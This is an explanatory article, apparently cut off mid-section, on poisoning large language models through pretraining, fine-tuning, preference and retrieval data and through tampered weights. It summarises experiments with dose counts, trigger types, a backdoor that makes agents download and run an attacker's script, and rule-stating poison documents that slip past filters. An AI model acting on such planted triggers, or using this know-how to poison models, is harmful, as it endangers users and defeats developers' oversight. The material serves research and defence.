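# Poisoning of large language models through training data, altered weights and retrieval data, and the precedent of malicious pickle files

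## How a language model is built and where it can be tampered with

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model is good at predicting what comes next in its training text. Developers write very little of that behaviour by hand, so anyone who can alter the training text or the weights can alter what the model does. Poisoning is deliberate tampering with the training data, the weights, or the retrieval data, which are the documents a finished system looks up when someone asks it a question.

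Poisoning is older than language models. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Researchers still disagree on what the term covers. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for altered training data, while others include a model that the attacker trains and then hands over.

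### From web text to a support chatbot

A hypothetical company, Ostley Boilers, wants a chatbot to answer its customers' questions. It will download an existing model, adjust it and connect it to the company's manuals rather than train a model from scratch. By the time the chatbot is ready, many people the company doesn't know will have contributed to it.

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which a developer gathers text, much of it from the public web, and trains the model to predict it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion weights, which is more text than anyone reads before training. It includes personal websites and blog posts, according to the account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of a study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. An attacker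 therefore needs only a web page that the developer collects, not access to the developer. Some publishers of datasets distribute a list of web addresses and leave the downloading to others, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. They recommend that the publisher supply a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, for the downloader to check. This check detects later changes to a file, but not text that was already poisoned when the publisher took the fingerprint.

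In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that such an outsider can only add documents to the pretraining text and knows nothing about the model's design, the rest of the data, the later training, or the instructions and software around the finished product. The attacker may contribute up to 0.1% of the text, which is 100 million tokens in their corpus of 100 billion. Anthropic considers percentages the wrong measure, because the data grows with the model and a fixed share of it soon becomes more poison than anyone could plausibly place. Its own experiments, reported in full in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), instead gave the attacker a fixed number of examples, and 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor. Both set-ups assume that the attacker can get the poison into the training set,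 which Anthropic regards as the attacker's main difficulty.

The training run happens on the developer's own machines, so interfering with it requires an insider, an intruder, or a tampered software library. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the source code as a separate kind of access and note that third-party libraries are often open source.

A pretrained model can continue text but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a useful one through fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The datasets for this stage are small and carefully chosen. Hu and colleagues treat them as clean because companies usually curate them in private. But the near-constant paper points out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.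 Preference data also often comes from a large number of people by design. To tamper with post-training data, an attacker needs a job handling it, an account on a labelling platform, or a dataset that other people choose to download. These are harder to get than a web page, but one person's contribution makes up a far larger share of a few thousand examples than of several trillion words.

At release, some developers keep the weights and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights on a public hub, a website for sharing models. The best-known hub is Hugging Face, and Fendley and colleagues put the downloads of its four most popular models at over 250 million. Anyone can take a published model, fine-tune it, merge it with another or edit its weights directly, and upload the result as a custom model. An attacker who does this has what Vassilev and colleagues call model control.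 The attacker doesn't have to get poisoned data past a filter, can use any training method, and can check that the tampering works before publishing the model, but still needs someone to download it.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a defender who trains a model, and so holds the suspect data and controls the training, and one who receives a finished model and holds only the weights. Ostley is in both positions because it downloads a custom model that a stranger uploaded, then fine-tunes it on old support emails, half of which came from customers. The fine-tuning may not remove any backdoor the stranger planted, since Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors survived both further fine-tuning and additional safety training.

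Finally, Ostley connects the model to a store of manuals, price lists and posts from its customer forum. When someone asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Employees can write to the store, suppliers can add to it by sending in manuals, and anyone can add to it by posting on the forum. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "resource control" for this kind of access, which doesn't involve changing the model's weights.

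### The basic formula

Iwahana and colleagues give a compact version of what happens in fine-tuning. The clean training set consists of inputs $x$ with their proper answers $y$. The attacker chooses a trigger $t$, the word, phrase or condition that is to set off the behaviour, attaches it to some inputs, and pairs each of these with an answer $y^*$ of the attacker's choice. The developer, unaware of this, trains on

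$$D = D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}, \qquad D_{\text{poison}} = \{(x_j + t,\; y_j^*)\}.$$

Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising

$$-\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p(y \mid x, \theta).$$

Nothing in that sum marks which pairs are poison. The procedure works as designed, and it teaches the clean pairs and the poisoned pairs in the same way. If the attack succeeds, the finished model $f$ gives a normal answer to $x$ but

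$$f(x + t) = y^*.$$

The plus sign stands for any way of including the trigger in the input. The trigger can be a rare word at any position, a style of writing or a grammatical construction. Pretraining text is not divided into questions and answers, so each stretch of text serves as $x$ and the text that follows it serves as $y$.

A learned behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present is a model backdoor. The payload is what the attacker wants to happen, here the answer $y^*$. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of triggered or targeted tests in which the attacker's intended result occurs:

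$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{tests in which the intended result occurs}}{\text{all triggered or targeted tests}}.$$

Papers that report an attack success rate differ widely in what they count as a success. Iwahana and colleagues tried to make models comply with harmful requests, and counted each of 99 replies as a success if a keyword search found no refusal in it. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the attacker's command appeared at least once, reasoning that a deployed system encounters the trigger repeatedly and the attacker needs to succeed only once. If each try independently had a 5% chance of success, the same model would score about 81% by the 32-try count. Attack success rates from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each was counted.

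A success rate also needs controls, and Hu and colleagues ran two. Unpoisoned models given the triggered prompts never produced the command, and poisoned models given prompts without the trigger produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. On general benchmarks, their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned one, so a buyer who looked only at such scores would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

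### What an attacker may be after

Some attackers only want to make the model perform worse. In 2008 researchers poisoned a spam filter with spam full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject good messages. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and consider it usually detectable because it lowers standard performance measures.

An attacker can also aim for a single, less noticeable change that is always present, which Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning. For example, Ostley's chatbot might tell every customer who asks that a recalled valve is safe. The attacker doesn't need to add anything to the customer's question, and the model's overall test scores barely change because hardly any test questions concern that valve. Targeted poisoning is also hard to investigate because language models get facts wrong without being poisoned, and one planted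 falsehood looks much like an ordinary error.

A backdoor is even harder to detect, because a tester who does not know the trigger will not set it off. It also requires more of the attacker, because the trigger has to reach the model again once the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about older predictive systems, note that only backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the later input. Hu and colleagues found a way to relax this requirement. One of their triggers was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the victim's own machine supplies during ordinary work. A backdoor with a more common trigger differs less from a permanent change. For example, a model that disparages a politician whenever the politician's name comes up could be classed as either.

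### Two meanings of "backdoor"

Press reports use "backdoor" both for code in or around a model file that runs on the computer of whoever loads it and for behaviour encoded in the model's weights. Microsoft distinguishes the two in presenting its research on a scanner for backdoored models.

Suppose an engineer at Ostley downloads a malicious model file saved as a pickle, a Python format that can run code when it is loaded. When the engineer loads the file, hidden code copies the customer database and sends it to an attacker. This happens before anyone uses the chatbot, and the model itself may be excellent. Malware scanners are the first line of defence, and they can search the file for the hidden code.

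Now suppose the file holds only numbers. The malware scan correctly finds nothing, because the file has no malicious code in it. The chatbot answers normally for months, until a message containing a certain product code triggers a reply with payment details that are not Ostley's. Wiping the server would not help, because Ostley would then reload the same weights.

"Backdoor" can refer to either malicious code in a model file or a hidden behaviour the model has learned. A count of malicious files doesn't measure how many models have learned a hidden behaviour. Both kinds of backdoor can, however, lead to the attacker's code running on the victim's machine. Hu and colleagues trained agents, models whose output other software executes as commands, to respond to a trigger by downloading and running a script of the attacker's choice. The script runs only because the surrounding software carries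 out what the model writes. Ostley's chatbot can only type replies, so the same backdoor would just make it print a strange line of text.

### Poisoning and prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model reads while it is working, such as a command on a web page to forward the user's email. It is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. Prompt injection does not alter the model, so the next answer is normal once the page is removed, whereas a model with poisoned weights keeps its behaviour wherever it is used.

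The standard references disagree about whether tampering with retrieval data counts as poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues classify the poisoning of a knowledge base as indirect prompt injection. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software security risks, counts tampering with pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding data (text in the numerical form that search systems use) as data poisoning. As in prompt injection, a planted document changes no weights. But it stays in the store until a relevant question retrieves it, it can affect every customer who asks, and it need not contain an instruction. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss a forum post that falsely says "this valve can be removed while hot", so it makes sense to treat tampering with retrieval data as poisoning.

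An attacker can also combine these techniques. Hu and colleagues placed one of their triggers, a string of rare characters, in a block of context attached to an ordinary task, much as an injection would arrive. The string triggered a rule already in the model's weights and contained no human-readable instruction.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

In a controlled experiment, researchers make the poison and train a comparable model without it, so they can attribute the change in behaviour to the poison and measure how much was needed. Because they insert the poison themselves, the experiment does not show whether a real attacker would have managed to insert it. Demonstrations are less controlled. For example, someone alters a model's weights and shows that the altered model passes for the original. One success proves that the attack is possible, but does not show how often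 it would work or whether any attacker has tried it.

Experiments start from the assumption that an outsider can change some of the text that developers collect. Measurements of real data sources show how much of that text an outsider could change, but not how the changes would affect a model. Case reports of malicious model files are the clearest evidence of real attackers on model hubs, but they concern code that runs when a file is loaded and are not evidence about learned behaviour.

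Tests of a detection method measure how many backdoors it finds and how often it raises a false alarm. Researchers plant nearly all of these backdoors, and real attackers may build theirs differently. Microsoft tried its scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports few false alarms, but the scanner needs the model files and works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. A clean result is some evidence that a model has no backdoor of that type.

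Only observation of deployed systems can show poisoning in the wild, meaning outside research, against real developers or users, but observers of these systems usually have the least evidence. An outsider sees a chatbot's answers and perhaps some suspicious web pages. Confirming an attack would require showing that the pages reached the training or retrieval data, that they caused the answers, and that whoever wrote them intended this effect, since poisoning is deliberate by definition.

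## Experiments with poisoned pretraining data

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers long tested poisoning mostly at later, cheaper stages of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) reported the first attempt to poison pretraining text and measure the effect in a finished chatbot. They trained five models, with 604 million to 7 billion weights, on the same 100 billion tokens and let the attacker control 0.1% of that text. They then fine-tuned each model on helpful and safe answers and trained it further on pairs of better and worse answers.

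Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks. Three used a trigger to try to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and tried to make the model prefer one product to another, or believe something false, for every user. After all the later training, the gibberish attack still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The attack on private instructions and the false beliefs also lasted. After safety training, the attack meant to produce harmful answers no longer measurably did so, although its trigger still made the model's replies incoherent. When the researchers repeated the gibberish attack with less poison, it clearly persisted when poison made up 0.001% of the text, or one token in 100,000.

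All five models were trained on the same amount of text, however, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model trained on ten times as much would need ten times as much poison.

### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* addressed that question by fixing the number of poisoned documents while the clean text grew. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. This ratio, called Chinchilla-optimal, is a common rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount, which made eight combinations of size and data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents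 at random positions to the data for each combination, and ran each of the resulting 24 configurations with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

A poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The effect is modest, but researchers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends. They can measure a backdoor for harmful answers only after safety training has taught the model to refuse, because before that the model will continue harmful text with or without a trigger.

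To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which describes how improbable a stretch of text is according to a language model. For tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose scores low because most words are fairly predictable from the words before them, and random tokens score very high. The researchers took 300 clean excerpts, let each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets. They regarded a rise of 50 as visible damage to the text. The result is an average over all the excerpts, so it can't be converted into an attack success rate.

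With 100 documents the attack failed at every model size, and with 250 it worked at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In the curves Anthropic published for 250 documents, perplexity rose latest and least in the 600-million-parameter model, ending about 240 above normal, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. The two largest models abruptly began producing gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after 150 to 250. If there is a trend in these runs, larger models needed slightly fewer poisoned documents.

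The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share of poison in the largest model's training text was

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%.$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text. Their share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, but the attack did not weaken. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's text, they would have had to write 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

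The older results look closer to the newer ones when the percentages are converted to token counts. The gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues clearly persisted at 0.001%, or a million tokens, but no longer clearly did at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. In the newer experiments, 420,000 tokens were enough and 168,000 were not. The documents and the later training differed, so the agreement is only rough, but in both sets of experiments the threshold for gibberish was somewhere in the hundreds of thousands of tokens.

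It is not clear why more clean text doesn't weaken the poison. The researchers point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The attacker probably also benefits because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so the extra clean documents don't contradict the planted rule.

### Switching languages, and the effect of further clean training

An orderly change in behaviour might be harder to plant than a collapse into gibberish, so the researchers also tried a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through instead of pretraining one from scratch. The model belongs to Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the intermediate stages of training.

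The researchers varied how often a batch (the group of texts that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights) contained poisoned examples, and how much of that batch was poisoned. Success again depended mainly on the total number of poisoned examples the model had seen, but the attack needed more of them to succeed when they filled a large part of each poisoned batch. The researchers suspect that a model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned text, and that putting the same number of examples into fewer batches leaves fewer of these adjustments.

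In a separate test, the researchers started from three points in Pythia's training, the last of which came after four times as much clean text as the first. All three versions learned the switch after about four batches made up entirely of poison. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 examples, many more than 250. The researchers say that filling whole batches with poison is inefficient, but the result is still a reason not to treat 250 as a universal number. The number needed still did not grow with the amount of clean text.

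The backdoor faded when training continued on clean text alone. The researchers trained several poisoned models for at least 1,700 more steps and saw the success rate decline slowly, at speeds that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about which kind lasts longest. In the model poisoned almost at the end of pretraining, the decline slowed as training went on, and the backdoor still partly worked when the original schedule ended. Immediately after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off this backdoor too, but this mostly stopped during the clean steps. Poison that comes early in training may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but also harder to trigger by accident.

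Training aimed at the planted behaviour removed it much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, and the success rate fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because whoever chose the examples knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German. The drop is also a reason not to read the main result as a working attack on a finished product. The near-constant paper does not claim such an attack, and its 72 models went through no post-training.

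### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The researchers then tested whether the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful questions paired with refusals, and an equal number of harmful questions containing a trigger and paired with compliant answers. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The models still refused harmful questions without the trigger.

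They fitted an equation to these results, with $n$ for the size of the dataset and $\beta$ for the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

To keep the success rate the same while $n$ grows, $0.86^{\beta}\log n$ has to stay constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies $\log n$ by 1.67, so $0.86^{\beta}$ must shrink by the same factor, which takes between three and four more poisoned examples. The number is "near-constant" in the sense that it grows this little when the dataset becomes a hundred times larger. The researchers acknowledge that other equations would fit the same range about as well, so this one isn't a reliable way to predict what happens at a billion examples.

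They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, whose weights are unpublished, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the backdoor for switching to German succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The backdoor for harmful requests followed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples than in Llama. The researchers could not explain this difference because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model.

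The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on other things, above all the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned ones at the highest rate tested and 90 at the lowest. The order of the examples also mattered, and an outsider controls neither that nor the learning rate. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Poisoned examples at the very end worked if there were about 100 or more, but not when the learning rate declined during training, as it often does.

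### A backdoor that runs commands

Few attackers would gain much from making a model output gibberish or unexpected German. Hu and colleagues instead chose a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, which could do serious damage. They followed this payload from the pretraining text to a finished agent.

The researchers trained models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, 0.1% of which was poison. All the later training was clean: fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, many of them terminal commands, then preference training for safety, and finally reinforcement learning on shell tasks. They repeated the process with three random seeds for each combination of model size, trigger and type of poison. They then gave each agent about 1,000 requests that contained its trigger. For one set of models,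 the trigger was the file path with a company's name in it, which they call an ordinary-string trigger. For the other, it was the string of rare characters.

The main measure, Pass@32, is lenient because a request counts as a success if any of 32 tries produces a malicious command. Pass@1 is the share of individual outputs that contain the command, which is closer to what a user would face in a single try. The table gives both measures for the more effective of the two kinds of poison, after all training and averaged over the three seeds.

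| Trigger | Model size | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The largest agent produced the command about half the time when it saw the ordinary trigger, but only 1.8% of the time when it saw the rare string. The successes with the rare string were concentrated in a small group of requests. If every request had had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command, about 44% of requests would have produced it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, and for those requests the command appeared roughly one time in six.

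The averages hide large differences between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% depending on the seed. The 4-billion-parameter model varied even more immediately after pretraining, when one run scored 1.3% and another 85.0%. After the model was fine-tuned into an agent, the lowest of the three runs scored 83.8%. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the conversation format in which they tested it. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the model learns that format. After fine-tuning, preference training left the success rate almost unchanged, and reinforcement learning lowered it modestly at most.

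The two triggers were tested with different kinds of request, so some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from how well the command suited the request. Requests with the ordinary trigger asked the agent to set up software, often with a remote script, so downloading and running a script was a natural response. For the rare trigger, the researchers removed download and installation requests and used unrelated shell tasks. Their trigger-free checks also used general shell tasks, so they don't show how the agent would have answered the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. The backdoor did not depend on memorised paths, though, since the 4-billion-parameter model responded as often to paths that were absent from the poison as to paths that were in it.

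Hu and colleagues searched the outputs for the command but did not run it. A second model checked commands from the ordinary-trigger agents and judged that 98.5% of them would have downloaded and run the script if pasted into a terminal. An agent's operator could still block the command or ask a person to confirm it.

### Documents that state a rule and documents that demonstrate it

A poisoned document can show the behaviour the attacker wants or describe it. Zhang and colleagues used demonstrations, which are invented conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds as the attacker wants. Hu and colleagues later compared demonstrations with documents that state the rule in prose, as if it were an ordinary technical fact. None of these documents looked like a conversation with an agent.

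Stating the rule worked far better than demonstrating it. In the 4-billion model with the ordinary trigger, Pass@32 after all training was 92.7% for statements and 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare trigger, it was 10.5% and 0.0%. The researchers' explanation is that a demonstration teaches a way of responding in one format, which thousands of clean conversations later overwrite, while a statement teaches something closer to a fact, which clean training in terminal use doesn't contradict. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The demonstrations also came in fewer writing styles, which may explain part of the gap.

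Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for anyone who filters data. A filter can look for the recognisable layout of mock conversations, but a false sentence in what looks like a manual or a forum answer has no such layout, and developers want to keep that kind of text.

### How far "near-constant" extends

The evidence so far suggests that a small, fixed number of documents does not also suffice for a payload like this one. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with less poison, using prose statements. The table shows Pass@32 for the rare trigger after all training, with one run per cell.

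| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model, 15B tokens | 1.7B model, 40B tokens | 4B model, 100B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| about 500,000 | not run | not run | 20.0% |

With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents also had no measured effect at any of the three sizes, and 2,500 had none in the two smaller models, the only ones tested with that many. The 1.4% in the table corresponds to a Pass@1 of 0.07%, or seven outputs in 10,000. It is higher than the 0.8% from twenty times as many documents, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to noise in single runs.

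The apparent contradiction between this result and the earlier one is hard to judge because the documents differed in length. In the earlier study, 250 gibberish documents totaling 420,000 tokens backdoored a 13-billion-parameter model. Here, ten times as many documents barely affected a smaller model, but they made up only 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, which is 500,000 tokens in total and about 200 per document. The two attacks therefore used nearly the same number of tokens, and the attack with 250 short documents used only about an eighth as many as the successful attack with 250 long ones. Neither study varied the length of documents while holding their number fixed, so it isn't clear whether the amount of poison should be measured in documents or tokens.

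The outcomes differed widely even with equal amounts of text, for at least three possible reasons that this comparison can't separate. An exact command is harder to learn than gibberish, because any random string counts as gibberish, while a single wrong character in the attacker's address makes the command useless. The agents also went through three stages of clean training that the gibberish models did not. Finally, the gibberish result is an average rise in perplexity, while the agent result is a count of complete commands.

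It can't refute the claim about counts either. That claim is that the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same as clean data grows, and a harder payload might need 500,000 at every scale instead of 250. The 50,000-document row comes closest to a test, since it holds the number of documents constant while the clean text grows from 15 to 100 billion tokens. The success rate went from 0.6% to 20.8% and back to 0.8%, which fits neither a fixed count nor a fixed share. In the main experiment, changing only the seed moved the 4-billion model's rate between 3.8% and 20.0%, so three single runs can't settle the question. A proper test would use a dose that reliably works, several seeds for each model size, and corpora of very different sizes. None of these studies ran such a test for commands, and Anthropic left open whether its finding extends to insecure code or to bypassing safety training.

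The attacker's workload depends on whether poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. If it requires a fixed share, each larger generation of models is harder to poison this way. If it requires a fixed number, more training data gives no protection, but a useful payload may still need many documents. Planting half a million documents takes far more work than planting 250, and these experiments did not measure how many documents planted on the web would reach a real training corpus.

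### Models of frontier size

The largest model in these experiments has 13 billion weights, and the largest that went on to full post-training as an agent has 4 billion. For the 520-billion-weight model mentioned earlier, 420,000 tokens of poison would be about 0.000004% of the estimated 11 trillion training tokens. Assuming that this much poison would still work means extending a pattern observed over a 22-fold range of model sizes by another factor of 40.

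The studies also disagree about how model size affects vulnerability. Poisoning made a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish about as easily as it did smaller models. In the agents, the attack's success rate rose steeply with size, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. However, they trained models of all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked their private instructions more readily, but saw no clear effect of size in their other attacks.

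Production training has steps that the experiments left out. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which they increase the share of high-quality text, and none of these studies tested whether a backdoor survives it. Hu and colleagues also added their poison to a corpus that others had already filtered, so their documents never had to pass the filters. Pages of random tokens would be unlikely to pass a filter that removes improbable text.

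To answer the question about size directly, Zhang and colleagues suggested that a developer could include a few harmless backdoors, at different doses, in a real training run and check at the end which of them still work. Only the companies that train the largest models can do this.

### A trigger that never appears in the data

All the attacks described so far leave the trigger in the training text, where a developer who suspected a particular phrase could search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn a response to a prompt even when neither the full prompt nor the response appears in its training data.

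They wanted to help the owner of a dataset find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner invents a secret prompt and a secret response, each a random string of tokens, and hides something in the dataset that will teach a model to answer the prompt with the response. If a model later does this, the owner has strong evidence that its developer used the data. An attacker could use the same method to train harmful behavior into a model.

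The method relies on how training changes a model. Each text that a model trains on pushes its weights in some direction, called the gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues first calculate the direction in which the secret pair $s$ would push the weights of a model they have trained themselves. They then search for a different text $x$ that pushes in nearly the same direction, by maximising

$$\cos\left(\nabla_\theta L(s),\; \nabla_\theta L(x)\right),$$

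where $L$ is the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, and the cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide. A model that trains on many such texts moves towards weights that produce the secret response, as though it had trained on the secret itself. The sample text they print does repeat a few words of the secret prompt, so fragments can occur in the data even though the whole never does.

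They tested this on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights, trained from scratch with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. They used a lenient criterion, counting a token of the secret response as correct if it was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. An unpoisoned model would meet this criterion by chance about 0.04% of the time, because the vocabulary has 49,136 tokens. For the 1.4-billion model, with four secrets and responses of five tokens each, they calculated a probability of about $10^{-55}$ of getting this result by chance. This is overwhelming evidence that the model learned something from the poison, but it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds.

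Bouaziz and colleagues also found that the indirect method was less effective than placing the secret pair directly in the data. The indirect method requires whoever makes the poison to train a comparable model first and to know which tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, the target uses. Knowing the target's exact size was less important, since poison made with a larger model worked well on a smaller one.

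The attack currently fails at routine data cleaning, because the poisoned texts read as word salad and an ordinary quality filter classified all of them as low quality. Cleaning would remove the poison without anyone knowing it was there, even though a search for the trigger would find nothing. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make such texts less conspicuous. They did not train their models beyond pretraining, so it is unknown whether a secret learned this way would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

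## Experiments with poisoned fine-tuning and preference data

A backdoor planted in pretraining text has to survive the post-training that turns the model into an assistant. Poisoned post-training data is introduced during that stage, so there is less training on clean data afterward that could overwrite what the model learns from it. The poisoned examples also already look like conversations.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists three sources of instruction data, the sample requests and answers used for fine-tuning: existing datasets, text generated by other models, and examples written by people. Outsiders can often contribute to this data. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) notes that FLAN-PaLM was trained on more than a thousand open datasets, that anyone could submit tasks to the Super-NaturalInstructions collection,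 and that OpenAI used prompts its customers had typed into its website. Preference data comes from paid annotators and sometimes from chatbot users. Developers of agents also train cheaper models on recordings of a strong model at work, so content from websites the strong model visits can end up in the training data.

Most of the attacks in this section needed between 50 and a few hundred examples. The format of the examples and their use late in training probably matter more than the size of the dataset. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that instruction datasets are small, but that is probably not why so few examples were enough, because dataset size made little difference in the fine-tuning runs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). As with pretraining, the harder part for an attacker is getting the examples into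 the dataset.

### A hundred poisoned instructions

Wan and colleagues tried to make a model treat any text containing a chosen phrase as favourable. They fine-tuned T5, an open language model, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, on the sentiment of reviews and the toxicity of comments. In five of the datasets they planted negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labelled as positive. They then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 tasks the model had not trained on. After training on 100 poisoned examples, 2% of the data, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall.

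A person checking the data would notice a hostile review marked "positive", so Wan and colleagues also tried examples with correct labels. They chose them by reasoning about a much simpler model, which gives each word or phrase a weight $w_i$, multiplies it by the number of times $x_i$ that it occurs, and adds up the results to get a score $s$. A high score means "positive". When this model trains on a text labelled positive, the slope of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight $w_T$ is

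$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1+e^{s}}.$$

Training raises the trigger phrase's weight most when the phrase occurs often and the model scores the text as negative. A lukewarm review that keeps repeating the phrase meets both conditions, and "positive" is still the correct label. A hundred such examples produced a misclassification rate of 55.6%, and 400 produced 77.6%. Relabelling the dataset by hand would not have stopped this attack, because the labels were already correct.

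In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the model fail at any task when the phrase appeared, using poisoned examples that had the phrase itself as the answer. The model's replies to triggered inputs shrank to an average of two characters, but only if the poisoned examples were spread across many tasks. When the researchers put 756 poisoned examples into two of the 756 training tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model given the same altered inputs. Spreading the same number over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. An attacker who controlled one or two contributed datasets would therefore have achieved little.

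### How a reward model passes on a tampered preference

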